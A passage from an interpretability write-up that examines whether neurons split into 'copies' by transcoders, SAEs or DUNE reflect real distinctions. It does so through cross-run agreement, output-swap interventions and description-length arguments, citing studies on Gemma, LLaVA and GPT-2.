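*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scores clusters of the image patches that activate a neuron. One part of the score is the mutual information between the clusters and the dataset's class labels, rescaled so that 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Another is how much better each cluster matches its closest text concept than the next closest. Both parts depend on outside labels, so a high score could reflect a distinction that the network doesn't make.

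### Does the same division return?

If the data determine how inputs are divided among a neuron's copies, a similar division should appear when training starts from new noise. To check this, a researcher can take pairs of inputs that activate the neuron and measure how often two runs agree on whether a pair belongs to the same copy. This rate needs to be corrected for chance. Random divisions agree on half of all pairs when there are two equally common copies, and on 86% when there are 13, about the average number per signed neuron in the transcoders above, because most pairs are then separated in both runs.

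DUNE's subunits were 91.7% similar across three repetitions on the same data, compared with 65.1% for transcoders with different random seeds. But DUNE has no random initial weights, so little could vary between runs. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, scored 100% because it always gives the same result, although its directions grouped similar images less well than the original neurons did.

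A division that recurs under new noise may still reflect only the shape of the data, as a cut across an elongated cloud of points does. Changing the data as well is a stricter test. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared SAEs trained on different datasets for two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features, depending on the pair. PCA directions mostly didn't match at all, and at most 15% did. The shared features therefore probably reflect more than the directions in which each dataset varies.

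Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match at every larger size they trained, up to 131,072 features. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned at a still larger size. A general feature may therefore be missing at one size only because the dictionary is too small to hold both it and its narrower versions.

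### Does removing each copy have a different effect?

One can test whether two copies mean different things by exchanging their outputs. On inputs that activate the first copy, one replaces its output with what the second copy would write at the same strength. If the model's predictions hardly change, the model doesn't use the difference between the copies. This is a better test than removing each copy separately, because removing copies that are active on different inputs will change the model's behaviour on different inputs even if the division is meaningless. It also helps to remove both copies together, because each may compensate for the other's absence, as some of the addition features in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to.

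Bağcı and colleagues removed DUNE subunits from LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. For a picture with a cake, they asked the model whether there was a cake and estimated how much each subunit contributed to the answer "Yes". They then suppressed the most important subunits and had the model describe the picture. At several rates of successful removal, the descriptions kept more of the other objects than when original neurons or SAE features were suppressed. The subunits thus separate some things that affect the model's output differently. But each intervention can suppress subunits from many neurons, so it doesn't compare subunits of the same neuron. Subunits of the same neuron also all feed into that neuron, so they can differ only in when they are active, whereas copies in a transcoder can also differ in what they write.

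Effects matter because a unit's strongest examples can be a poor guide to what it does. The gated MLPs that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B contain a clear case. As these students became narrower, fewer neurons of the original layer, the teacher, had a match in them:

| Neurons in the student | Teacher neurons with a match | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 0.023 |
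| 5,120 | 28.2% | – |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | – |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 0.152 |

Strongly active neurons were more likely to have a match. A neuron's mean squared activation predicted whether it had a match, with an AUC of 0.73 in the widest student and 0.94 in the narrowest.

The student reproduced the effect of some teacher neurons that had no match. To find them, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the output along each neuron's outgoing direction. They defined the neuron's separation as the difference between the average on tokens where it was among the 32 most active neurons and the average on all other tokens, divided by the standard deviation. In the student with 2,560 neurons, about 9% of teacher neurons had a match under a looser criterion. Another 7% had no match, but the student preserved at least 70% of their separation.

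One of these teacher neurons responds to opening parentheses. A student neuron also responds to them, but it writes in a different direction and contributes −6.2 to a total separation of +1.8. A neuron whose strongest examples are em dashes contributes +3.1. Someone matching neurons by their examples would choose the parenthesis neuron, although its effect in the teacher neuron's direction has the opposite sign.

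The evidence that the student represents such neurons is modest. A regression on the student's neurons explained 62% of the variance in the activations of unmatched teacher neurons with high separation, compared with 53% for similarly active neurons that were neither matched nor well separated.

### Does the division shorten the description?

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging a dictionary by how many bits it takes to transmit its feature activations. If L0 of D features are active, and each activation needs B bits, the description length is at most about

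L0 (B + log₂ D)

where log₂ D is the cost of identifying an active feature. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per activation, this is about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, though without the SAE's reconstruction error.

Their simplest example has two properties, A and B, which are either present or absent. A dictionary can have one feature for each, with both active when the properties occur together. Or it can have three features that are never active together, for A alone, B alone and both. If the probabilities are p_A, p_B and p_AB, the values are

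| Dictionary | L0 | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | p_A + p_B | H(p_A) + H(p_B) |
| Three features | p_A + p_B − p_AB | H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB) |

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the average number of bits needed to say whether something with probability p is present. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly. The split always lowers L0 if the properties ever occur together, because one feature then replaces two.

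The description length depends on how strongly the properties are correlated. Suppose each is present 10% of the time. If they are independent, they occur together 1% of the time, and the split lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If they occur together 8% of the time, the split shortens the description to 0.69 bits. The description is the same length with or without the split at a correlation of about 0.16, so giving the combination its own feature can shorten the description even if the combination isn't very common.

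The same calculation applies to copies. Suppose a feature is active 10% of the time and 25 copies divide its inputs equally, with one active at a time. L0 stays at 0.1, but specifying which features are active takes 0.94 bits instead of 0.47. The division has to offset this increase by reducing the reconstruction error or making other features unnecessary. In a dictionary of 262,144 features with 7 bits per activation, describing each active feature takes about 25 bits, and specifying which of 25 copies is active takes log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits. The division therefore offsets the extra bits if it makes one other active feature unnecessary roughly every fifth time that a copy is active.

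Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of various widths and sparsities on images of handwritten digits and compared those that had the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description learned features like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs learned nearly whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments. Applying this description-length criterion to copies would require training several transcoders, with different numbers of copies per neuron, to the same reconstruction error.

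The criterion depends on the activations, not on what the network does with them. Splitting a continuous cloud of inputs along its long axis can shorten the description even if swapping the copies' outputs would change none of the model's predictions.
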